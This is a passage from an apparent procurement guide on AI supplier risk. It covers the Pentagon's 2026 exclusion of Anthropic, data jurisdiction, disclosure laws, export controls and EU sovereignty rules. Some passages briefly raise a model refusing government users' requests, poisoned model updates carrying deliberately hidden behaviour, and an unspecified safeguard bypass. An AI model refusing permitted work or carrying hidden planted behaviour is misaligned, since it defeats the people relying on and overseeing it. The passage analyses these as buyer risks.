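In March 2026 the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, used both statutes against Anthropic. Lawfare called the section 3252 designation unprecedented. US defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024. From March 2025 they also used Claude Gov, a version for national security users, through partner companies' platforms. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, and a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for defence work had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

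In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

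Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next afternoon, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

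Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, then wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. According to the San Francisco judgment, the Pentagon's chief information officer issued the removal order on 5 March, giving the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and extending the prohibition to defence contractors' contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeal ruling, dates the order 6 March. Either way, the deadline fell at the start of September.

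Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to file two cases because only the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion under section 4713. On 26 March, a court in San Francisco suspended the February orders and the section 3252 designation. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the section 4713 exclusion, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime procurement. According to MeriTalk, contractors therefore still could not use Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

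On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the San Francisco court ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for public criticism, and had not given it a hearing first. She also found that section 3252 did not apply, because Anthropic was not an "adversary" intent on subversion. The risk assessment had come from Michael instead of the intelligence under secretary, and the letters to Congress did not discuss lesser measures. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for banning contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin also thought the stated reasons were a pretext, partly because Michael had emailed Amodei about a contract the day after the designation, saying "we are very close here". Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by ordinary means.

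The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under section 4713 on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national security risk. The majority held that notice after the decision was enough, because the Pentagon gave it promptly and then let the company contest the exclusion. It rejected the First Amendment claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company advocated AI regulation.

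Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes, though the judges disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Contractors have to keep Claude out of their work for the Pentagon, but neither statute currently stops a civilian agency from buying it. This could change again, because on 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case before the same panel or the full court. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

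### Whether Anthropic could alter or disable a deployed model

Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". If Anthropic could do this, the Pentagon would have had a supply-chain problem in the ordinary sense, whatever Anthropic's contract terms.

Anthropic answered with sworn declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector. They said that once the company hands a model over to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it can't access the model, alter it, shut it down or see the Pentagon's requests. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't access the scores and the monitor can't intervene. The model's weights stay fixed, and to change anything, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies would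 test before deciding whether to install it.

The government offered no evidence against this. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his declaration a week later, he dropped the claim and discussed the risk from model updates. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and that the danger was a poisoned new version.

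This evidence is strong but narrow. It came from the company, but the government had every reason to rebut it and didn't. It covers only Claude Gov as installed on national security systems. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene in real time, so a utility that uses it over the internet can't rely on the judgment for reassurance. On the risk of a poisoned update, Lin noted that the Pentagon controls when it installs a new model and had not shown that its tests would miss a planted weakness. She was ruling on the evidence before her and did not need to settle the technical question of whether any test can reliably find behaviour that a developer has deliberately hidden.

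A model that nobody can alter may still refuse a task because its developer trained it to. The D.C. Circuit's majority relied on this point, with Katsas writing that Anthropic encodes restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The government repeatedly cited an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but Lin found that it involved the commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found that the two disputed limits existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on Claude Gov. A buyer therefore has to ask separately what the contract forbids, what the model is trained to refuse, and what the supplier can change after delivery.

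### Whether refusal or distrust is enough without hostile intent

The government's best argument is that a commander whose model won't process a target list loses that function whether the developer meant well or badly. Section 4713 refers to "any person", where the older law has "an adversary", and the majority found no requirement of bad motive in the rest of the wording. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical account by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, reports that Katsas took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

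The Pentagon also had some reason for uncertainty. Michael declared that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to phone the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic presumably saw this as flexibility, but military staff would have to make the call during an operation and might be refused. Later an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in an overseas operation. The D.C. Circuit treated this as a dispute that left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin noted that the record didn't show what had worried the executive, that Anthropic had done nothing to stop the use, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection.

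The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeal judges that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Restrictions can change faster than a weapons programme, and inspecting a model's inner workings doesn't reveal what its developer has put there. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A buyer that can't inspect the product has to rely on the supplier, and the government said it no longer trusted Anthropic. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that sided with the Pentagon, made a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argued that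 a vendor of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

The words around "otherwise manipulate" in the statute support Anthropic's reading. The phrase ends a list that begins with sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, and a general term at the end of such a list normally takes its meaning from the items before it. Judge Karen Henderson's dissent, as quoted by CCIA, concluded from the text and the legislative history that Congress meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". A contract term is not deceptive, since the customer has read it. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says Henderson argued that Anthropic did meet the definition, which contradicts the quoted dissent and is probably a mistake.) Frazier (2026),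 in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a narrower set of threats.

Henderson also objected that the majority's reading has no clear limit. Under it, any contractor able and willing to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable would count as certain to "manipulate" its product. Software licences contain many such restrictions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the rehearing petition's warning of "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors. Opacity doesn't limit the reading either, because all large models are opaque. Lin recorded the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left only the government's distrust, which she traced to Anthropic's statements in the press.

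The majority could reply that the statute also requires exclusion to be necessary and lesser measures to be unavailable. This would be a good answer if courts examined those findings closely, but the D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon considerable deference, and Lin found nothing in the record before her to show that anyone had considered lesser measures. The wording of section 4713 favours the government more than that of section 3252, but an openly negotiated contract term is still hard to describe as manipulation. European defence procurement law avoids this problem by letting a buyer reject an unreliable bidder without accusing it of anything like sabotage.

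A supplier's refusal to allow some uses is a risk for the buyer however the courts classify it, and the warning signs are public. A contractor can compare the supplier's usage policy with the uses its government customer insists on. If the customer demands "any lawful use" and the supplier forbids two of those uses, the contractor should plan for the supplier's exclusion before anyone announces it.

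### The first days of a withdrawal

Most agencies acted before the paperwork arrived and did not use the six months. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the rest of the government, suspended all Anthropic models on its USAi platform on 27 February, the day of the President's post. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). The next day, a Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a pending request to authorise a Claude model.

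The Treasury announced on Monday 2 March that it was ending all use of Claude, and had removed it from its systems by the end of the week. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and issued stop-work orders. Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March, and Homeland Security leaders called for firewall blocks. Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services, which was disabling its enterprise version of Claude, received instructions on 2 March, after the order had arrived, to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

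Contractors had less information to work from. Hegseth's post barred all business with Anthropic, while the formal letter covered only procurements for national security systems. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with questions. One partner moved a Food and Drug Administration contract to a competing model, although the agency has nothing to do with defence. Trade associations told the San Francisco court that their members had terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude. After the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Blank Rome, advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Stopping entirely is the simplest way to comply, but it gives up lawful uses that a company may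 be able to keep separate.

A US designation does not bind a British police force or a European grid operator. Either can still lose the service if its software vendor also sells to the Pentagon and decides to maintain only one version of the product, so buyers should ask their vendors whether this could happen.

A buyer that learns of an exclusion should take these steps, starting on the first day:

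1. **Get the order itself.** Write down the legal authority, the companies and products it names, the systems it covers and the deadline. If there is only a social media post, ask the contracting officer in writing what applies in the meantime.
2. **Sort the uses.** Go through the dependency list and mark each use as covered, not covered or unclear. Include products from other vendors that contain the model, and send those vendors the same question.
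3. **Stop new use where the order applies.** Block new accounts and projects first. For uses already running, check whether the order allows a transition period, and ask for an exception in writing if a tier 1 or tier 2 task has no substitute yet.
4. **Save what the replacement will need.** Export the standing instructions, logs and test cases while the account still works. In February some agencies lost access within hours.
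5. **Move the most critical tasks first.** Test the substitute on each task before relying on it, and have staff do the work by hand where it fails.
6. **Ask about finished work.** Identify code and documents that the model helped to produce, and get the customer's written view on whether they may stay. Don't delete them before the answer arrives.
7. **Record the costs.** Keep the hours and invoices for the change separate from ordinary work, in case the contract or a later ruling allows recovery.
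8. **Set a date to check again.** Between 27 February and 25 September 2026, officials and judges changed or confirmed Anthropic's legal position at least six times. One named person should follow the court docket, and nobody should restore access until the contracting officer confirms in writing that a new ruling applies to the buyer's own contract.

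## Finding out which governments can obtain the data or stop the service

If no law excludes the supplier, the buyer can start on the jurisdiction test. Suppliers often answer questions about jurisdiction by offering "data residency", a promise to keep the customer's data in a country or region the customer chooses. The phrase runs together three questions that need separate answers:

- Where do the companies involved process and store the data?
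- Which governments can compel one of them to disclose it?
- Who can order the service stopped, or decide to stop it?

A data residency promise covers only where the data is stored. If a Dutch water company uses an American developer's model in a Frankfurt data centre, the data stays in Germany, but a US court can order the developer to hand it over, and the US government can try to stop the developer from serving Dutch customers.

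To answer all three, the buyer records where each company on the dependency list is registered, who ultimately owns it, where its machines are, and from which countries its staff can reach them. Support staff are easy to forget, but under British and EU data protection law, a contractor in India opening a log stored in Dublin usually counts as an international transfer of data, even though no file has moved.

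### Where the data goes

A provider can store data in one country and process it in another. OpenAI's *Your data* lists ten regions where API customers can store their data. OpenAI also runs the model within the region in three of them: the United States, Europe and, for some models, the United Arab Emirates. In the other seven, including the United Kingdom, it may process requests elsewhere and hold them there temporarily. A British police force that selects the UK region could therefore be sending interview transcripts abroad.

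OpenAI may keep account details, usage statistics and support requests outside the chosen region, and its data residency promise does not cover what a connected tool does with the text it receives. For requests to its European and US addresses, OpenAI has Cloudflare, another American company, decrypt the traffic within the region, which adds Cloudflare to the buyer's list of dependencies. The buyer should ask where every step takes place, from decryption and safety filtering to logging and technical support, because "hosted in the EU" may refer only to where the data is stored.

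### What the service holds and for how long

A government can only obtain data that somebody still has. An AI service creates records as it works, in addition to any files the customer stores. These are OpenAI's default retention periods for its programming interface.

| What the service holds | How long OpenAI keeps it by default |
|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs in abuse-monitoring logs, which OpenAI uses to detect misuse | Up to 30 days |
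| Responses stored so that the customer's software can retrieve them | At least 30 days, unless the customer turns storage off |
| Ongoing conversations stored on OpenAI's servers | Until deleted |
| Caches, which hold partly processed prompts so that the model can answer faster | Up to 24 hours, encrypted |
| Uploaded files and the search indexes built from them | Until deleted, and in some cases for 30 days afterwards |
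| Fine-tuning jobs | Until deleted |

The long-lived items at the bottom deserve the most attention. A search index stores passages of text alongside lists of numbers, called embeddings, that represent their meaning. John Morris and colleagues at Cornell showed in 2023 that they could reconstruct 92 per cent of short passages exactly from the embeddings alone. A fine-tuned model can also reproduce fragments of the text used to train it, so a force that fine-tunes a model on case files should protect the new weights as it protects the files.

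Many suppliers offer zero data retention, which means they do not keep prompts and outputs after answering. OpenAI requires each customer to get approval for it, and it does not cover stored files, search indexes or fine-tuning. OpenAI also reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for particular customers, with written notice.

Data retention can depend on which model the buyer wants. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires at least 30 days' retention for the company's strongest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, on its own platform and on those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because some misuse shows up only across many requests. Eligible customers can temporarily keep zero retention for internal uses while Anthropic introduces an arrangement that stores the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Under that arrangement, the question is which governments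 can make the cloud company running the infrastructure disclose the data. A buyer whose security approval assumed zero retention under an older Claude model should reopen that approval before upgrading.

A court order also overrides a deletion schedule. On 13 May 2025, in the copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and others, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered consumer ChatGPT and ordinary use of the API, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero retention, for whom there was nothing to preserve. It applied to new data until 26 September. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld this in January 2026. None of the users was a party to the case, and no government had requested the data.

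### Who can compel disclosure

Among US laws, European buyers ask most about the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires providers of communication, storage and processing services to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they keep it. A hosted model fits the description of such a service fairly well. In October 2025 *Forbes* reported the first known federal warrant for a user's ChatGPT prompts, in a child exploitation investigation.

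The Act did not create a new kind of search, and US investigators still normally need a warrant to read stored content, which requires a judge to find probable cause that it contains evidence of a crime. Since 2017, the Justice Department has advised prosecutors to approach an organisation directly, before its cloud company, where that would not harm the investigation. If the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States, a provider can ask a court to cancel an order when complying would break the law of a country with a CLOUD Act agreement. Britain and Australia have such agreements. The Act does not oblige a company to decrypt data it has no means of decrypting.

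Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) matters more to a defence ministry. It lets US intelligence agencies compel service providers to help collect the communications of non-Americans abroad, without a warrant for each target. A special court approves the categories of intelligence and the procedures once a year, and analysts then choose the targets, who numbered about 290,000 in 2024. The agencies may collect only foreign intelligence and may not target Americans or anyone in the United States. These limits protect an American police force reasonably well and a Danish hospital to some degree, but they do little for a foreign army, because much of the law's purpose is to collect information about foreign armed forces. Congress widened the definition of a service provider in 2024 and renews the power for only a few years at a time, so the buyer should check the text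 in force.

Suppliers mostly reply that disclosure is rare. Amazon has said that since it began counting in 2020 it has not given the US government any enterprise or government content stored outside the United States. Microsoft says it challenges requests it considers unfounded and tries to redirect them to the customer. On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without French consent. He said under oath that he could not, but that it had never happened.

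The record suggests that a criminal warrant for a European public body's files is unlikely. It is weaker evidence about intelligence collection, because companies are allowed to publish the number of national security demands only in broad bands and cannot tell the customers concerned. A risk manager can reasonably accept the risk of a criminal warrant for payroll queries but refuse to put operational plans into the same service.

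Buying from a European company reduces this exposure but does not always remove it. In September 2025 an Ontario court upheld an order for the French company OVHcloud to give Canadian police account data held on servers in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud has a Canadian subsidiary. French law restricts such disclosures, so the company faced conflicting duties. European states have similar powers. Since August 2026 the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let authorities in one member state order a provider in another to produce data, normally within ten days, wherever the data is. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act also reaches some companies overseas. An American buyer considering a French or British model should likewise check whether those countries' governments could obtain its data or stop the service.

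### What encryption can and cannot do

With ordinary cloud storage, a customer can encrypt its files before uploading them and keep the key, so the cloud company can disclose only encrypted data. Many AI suppliers also offer customer-managed keys, including Anthropic, which offers them to eligible organisations for retained data.

Customer-managed keys give narrower protection for AI because the supplier's computers must decrypt the prompt, run the model on it and produce an answer. For those seconds, the text is readable on machines the supplier controls. Afterwards, the keys protect the stored copy. If the customer withdraws the key, the supplier can no longer open that copy, but the service usually stops working as well. The keys also protect less if they are kept in a vault run by the supplier, where the supplier can reach them, than if they are kept on the customer's premises.

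Confidential computing protects the text during processing. A processor mode encrypts the working memory and blocks the company operating the machine from accessing it. Before sending anything, the customer's software requests a signed report, called an attestation, on the hardware and program that will process the text, and releases the key only if the report matches the expected values. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can run models this way. A supplier served with a disclosure order would then have much less to hand over.

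Confidential computing still has gaps. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secrets from the confidential computing features of Intel and AMD processors and undermine Nvidia's. An attacker needs physical access to the server, which the data centre's operator has but most criminals do not. A sealed environment also protects less if the program inside it copies prompts to a log for abuse monitoring. The buyer should ask whether the attestation covers the graphics processors as well as the main processor, who can change the approved program, and what leaves the sealed environment. Confidential computing does not prevent anyone from switching the service off.

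### Police records

American police forces must follow the FBI's Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy when they handle information from the bureau's shared systems, such as criminal histories and fingerprint records. The policy restricts cloud storage of this information to the United States, its territories, tribal lands and Canada. Suppliers must sign a security addendum, and staff with access to the unencrypted information must pass fingerprint-based background checks.

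A force can reduce the number of people who need checks by encrypting its stored records and keeping the keys. This is harder with a hosted model because the records have to be readable during processing, so the force should ask which employees of the integrator, the cloud company and the developer could see a prompt, including those who review flagged content. The FBI does not certify products, so "CJIS compliant" in a brochure is the supplier's own claim. The force should ask the state agency responsible for the connection to the FBI about compliance.

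In the United Kingdom, Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 sets separate rules for police and other law enforcement bodies. A supplier that processes personal data for a force may act only on the force's instructions and needs written authorisation before it brings in another processor. The force must keep logs of who consulted or disclosed records in its automated systems, so it must log a model's searches of case files. EU countries have comparable national laws under the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, on which Part 3 was based.

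Overseas transfers caused the main dispute. As enacted, Part 3 assumed that data sent abroad would normally go to another law enforcement authority, and it allowed transfers to anyone else only case by case and under strict conditions. A cloud company with support staff in many countries does not fit this scheme well. In January 2023 Police Scotland began a pilot of a digital evidence system from the American company Axon, hosted on Microsoft Azure. The Scottish Police Authority had already identified the CLOUD Act as a risk in its own assessment, and that April the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner formally demanded an explanation from the force. In 2024 *Computer Weekly* published correspondence in which Microsoft told the authority that it could not guarantee that police data in its public cloud would stay in the UK. The Information Commissioner's Office considered that forces could use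 such services lawfully with suitable safeguards.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since amended Part 3. A force may now send data to a processor abroad under a compliant contract, as long as the protection there is not materially lower than in the UK. This settles much of the argument about whether such transfers can be lawful, but a force still has to know where the data goes to judge the protection there. In 2025 *Computer Weekly* reported that Microsoft had declined to give the Scottish authority its risk assessments for some of the countries involved in Office 365. If a supplier refuses such a request, the force should keep that category of data out of the service until it has an answer.

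### Who can stop the service

A government can use sanctions to cut off a foreign customer from a service. In February 2025 President Trump issued an order allowing sanctions against officials of the International Criminal Court, and the United States applied them to its prosecutor, Karim Khan. American companies then risked penalties for serving him. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended services to the court and had been in contact with it throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. It is not clear from public accounts who decided to disconnect him. The court later chose to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

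EU sanctions can also lead an American supplier to stop a service outside the EU. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refinery company partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. A few days later Microsoft, an American company, cut off Nayara's email and Teams in India, although neither Indian nor American law required it to. Microsoft restored them after Nayara went to the Delhi High Court. An infrastructure operator therefore has to consider its own shareholders' nationality and the sanctions of every jurisdiction where its supplier does significant business.

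In June 2026, the US government applied export controls to AI models themselves. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received an order on 12 June to suspend access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. The government was concerned about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, with access through the cloud platforms to follow.

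Buyers who depended on Fable 5 lost access for at least nineteen days, longer than even the two weeks suggested above for tier 4 uses. American customers lost access too, so buying from a domestic supplier did not protect them. A group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so customers whose software could run on an older version could switch to one. The restored Fable 5 also had a new safety filter, which blocked more harmless requests during routine coding.

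The order's legal basis was unusual. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department relied on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the licence requirement to every foreign person worldwide. The department also treated using a model over a network as an export, although it had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not one. A bill before Congress would have granted power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked it. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

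These objections may limit later orders, but they did not help on the evening of 12 June. Anthropic said publicly that it thought the order was mistaken, but complied the same day. In April 2025, Microsoft promised to go to court against any order to suspend its European cloud operations. Such a commitment is worth having in a contract, but the service may be down while the judges decide. Buyers may also get no warning. The breadth of the June order was new, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department regularly sends private letters of this type about semiconductors and does not publish them.

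Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* advises customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. This applies to American buyers too. A US utility with Canadian engineers should know which of its accounts belong to foreign nationals, because a future order might let everyone else keep access.

A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 controls access to chips instead of models. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies that are based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is based in one. It also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for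 some US-based companies. The rule does not target British or German buyers, but if a buyer's supplier has its spare capacity in Malaysia, replacing or adding machines there may take longer. This risk belongs in the entry for the data centre layer.

Suppliers can also withdraw service under their own rules. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of supported countries. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported places such as China. A British utility with a majority owner in Hong Kong could be barred under this rule even if it met every requirement of British law. The same month, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, without any government ordering it to, after finding evidence supporting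 press reports that the unit had used its cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Supplier policies can disrupt a defence buyer as much as the US designation of Anthropic did, and suppliers can change them with much less procedure.

Finally, the buyer's own authorities may remove a model. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it can require a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Act exempts AI systems supplied exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but an army that uses the ordinary commercial version could still lose it. Police forces have no such general exemption. The Commission can first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, so an order under Article 93 is likely to come with more notice than the June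 order did.

### How the EU grades cloud sovereignty

The Commission has tried to turn these concerns into a score in its Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025, written for its own cloud purchases. The framework grades each supplier under eight headings, from 0 (no sovereignty) to 4 (full sovereignty). The buyer sets a minimum grade for each heading, then ranks the bidders by a weighted total. Supply chain counts for 20 per cent of the total; strategic control, operations and technology for 15 per cent each; legal exposure, data and AI, and security for 10 per cent each; and environmental sustainability for 5 per cent.

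A buyer outside the Commission can use the same headings but should be careful with the total score. Legal exposure counts for only a tenth of it, so a supplier could get no points for legal exposure and still beat a rival that did slightly worse on everything else. The minimum grades prevent this only if the buyer sets them high enough for the intended use.

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would make a related scheme binding on public bodies. The Commission presented it on 3 June 2026, nine days before the US order. According to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, member states would carry out sovereignty risk assessments, and public bodies would then buy at one of four assurance levels. The conditions and expected shares below come from William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*.

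| Level | Main conditions | Expected share of public-sector workloads | Open to a US-owned supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU; no duty to report unexploited vulnerabilities to foreign authorities | About 70% | Yes |
| 2 | Operating staff also in the EU; EU cloud certificate; measures against foreign access to data and exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls | About 20% | Perhaps, with a separate European operation |
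| 3 | EU ownership and control, with an exception for countries the Commission recognises | Most of the remainder | In practice, only through a joint venture |
| 4 | No foreign control of the supplier or of the development of its software, and no exception | About 1% | No |

Level 1 mainly concerns location. Level 2 addresses whether a government can obtain the data or stop the service. An American AI developer would find Level 2 hard to meet because it is subject to US export law and cannot promise that its service will escape a US export order. At Level 3, a British supplier would need the Commission to recognise the United Kingdom. Level 4 raises a problem that is new for cloud rules. If a model counts as a software component, a European company running American or Chinese weights in its own data centre might not qualify.

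Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) lists defence, law enforcement and national security among the sectors covered. Buyers in those fields have reason to follow the negotiations, but they can't yet cite the levels as law. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still described the text as a proposal on 18 November, and William Fry considers adoption before 2027 unlikely. Critics object to the Act for opposing reasons. Peters (2026) presents the trade association CCIA's objection in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) argues that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo, partly because its stricter levels depend on a narrow test of "public order". This second criticism has some force, because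 if 70 per cent of workloads stay at Level 1, as expected, most public bodies could keep their present suppliers and exposure to US law.

### What each remedy fixes

| Remedy | Where is the data processed? | Who can compel disclosure? | Who can stop the service? | Cost in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional hosting by a foreign supplier | Settled, if the promise covers processing and support | Unchanged | Unchanged | Small: some features missing, sometimes a surcharge |
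| Sovereign cloud owned by a foreign company but run by local staff | Settled | Harder in practice, but the parent company remains subject to its home state | Mostly unchanged | Moderate: fewer models, often released later |
| Sovereign cloud run by a domestic company on foreign software | Settled | Mainly the buyer's own state | A foreign order can stop updates and support before it stops the machines | Moderate to high, depending on which models the developer allows there |
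| Domestic developer and host | Settled | Mainly the buyer's own state, plus any state where the supplier has a subsidiary | Mainly the buyer's own state and the supplier | Varies by task; the choice of models is small |
| Self-hosting on the buyer's own premises | Settled | The buyer's own state | Nobody can remotely withdraw a copy already held, but licences, updates and spare parts may end | High for the hardest tasks, since the leading US developers don't publish their strongest weights |

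Regional hosting is the cheapest remedy and the first that suppliers offer. OpenAI charges 10 per cent more for it on eligible models released since 5 March 2026, and does not offer its fast mode for GPT-6 Astra with European data residency. This is a modest price for meeting a legal duty to keep data in the EU, but poor value if the buyer is mainly worried that a foreign government could order the supplier to hand over data or stop the service.

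"Sovereign cloud" has no settled meaning, so the buyer should ask who owns the operating company and what would happen if the foreign partner stopped cooperating. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales, runs Google's cloud software under French control. It could resist a US demand for data better than Google could, but it would still need Google's security updates. Defence buyers can go further by putting the whole system on a site with no outside connection. NATO's communications agency agreed in November 2025 to buy a version of Google's cloud that works this way. Google then has no live connection it could use to read prompts or switch off a model, although the buyer still relies on Google for new versions.

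The loss of capability depends on the task. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* warns that sovereignty rules could push institutions towards certified providers that cannot support serious AI workloads. This concern is fair for analysing a large codebase or a complicated intelligence file, but less so for transcribing interviews, which a small self-hosted model may do well enough. The buyer can measure the loss by running fifty of its own past cases on both services and counting the errors that staff would have had to correct. Many of the strongest models available for download are Chinese, so anyone considering self-hosting should repeat the exclusion check before testing.

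Buyers can choose different remedies for different uses. A grid operator might use regional hosting for drafting reports, where disclosure would be embarrassing and a stoppage would be tolerable, and self-host the model that reads network diagrams. If the only worry is a stoppage, it may be cheaper to keep the foreign service and run a local model as a reserve.

Preferring a domestic supplier also needs a legal basis. In Britain, the Procurement Act 2023 lets an authority exempt a contract from some or all of its rules in the interests of national security. Under UK Government guidance, AI purchases do not qualify automatically. The authority has to decide case by case, respect trade agreements and record its reasons in writing when it makes the decision. It may not use the exemption to gain an economic advantage for itself. Recording only that a supplier is American and therefore unsafe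 would be weak support for an exemption. The decision is much easier to defend if the record identifies the data, the foreign power that could obtain it or stop the service, and the reason a lesser measure such as regional hosting would not be enough.

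## Checking a model's origin, integrity and conduct

A supplier can pass the legal checks and keep all the data in the right country, but still deliver a model that somebody has tampered with, or one that causes harm without any tampering. The supply-chain test, in its general sense, covers both risks. The table lists the checks in the order a buyer should do them.

| Check | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
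|---|---|---|
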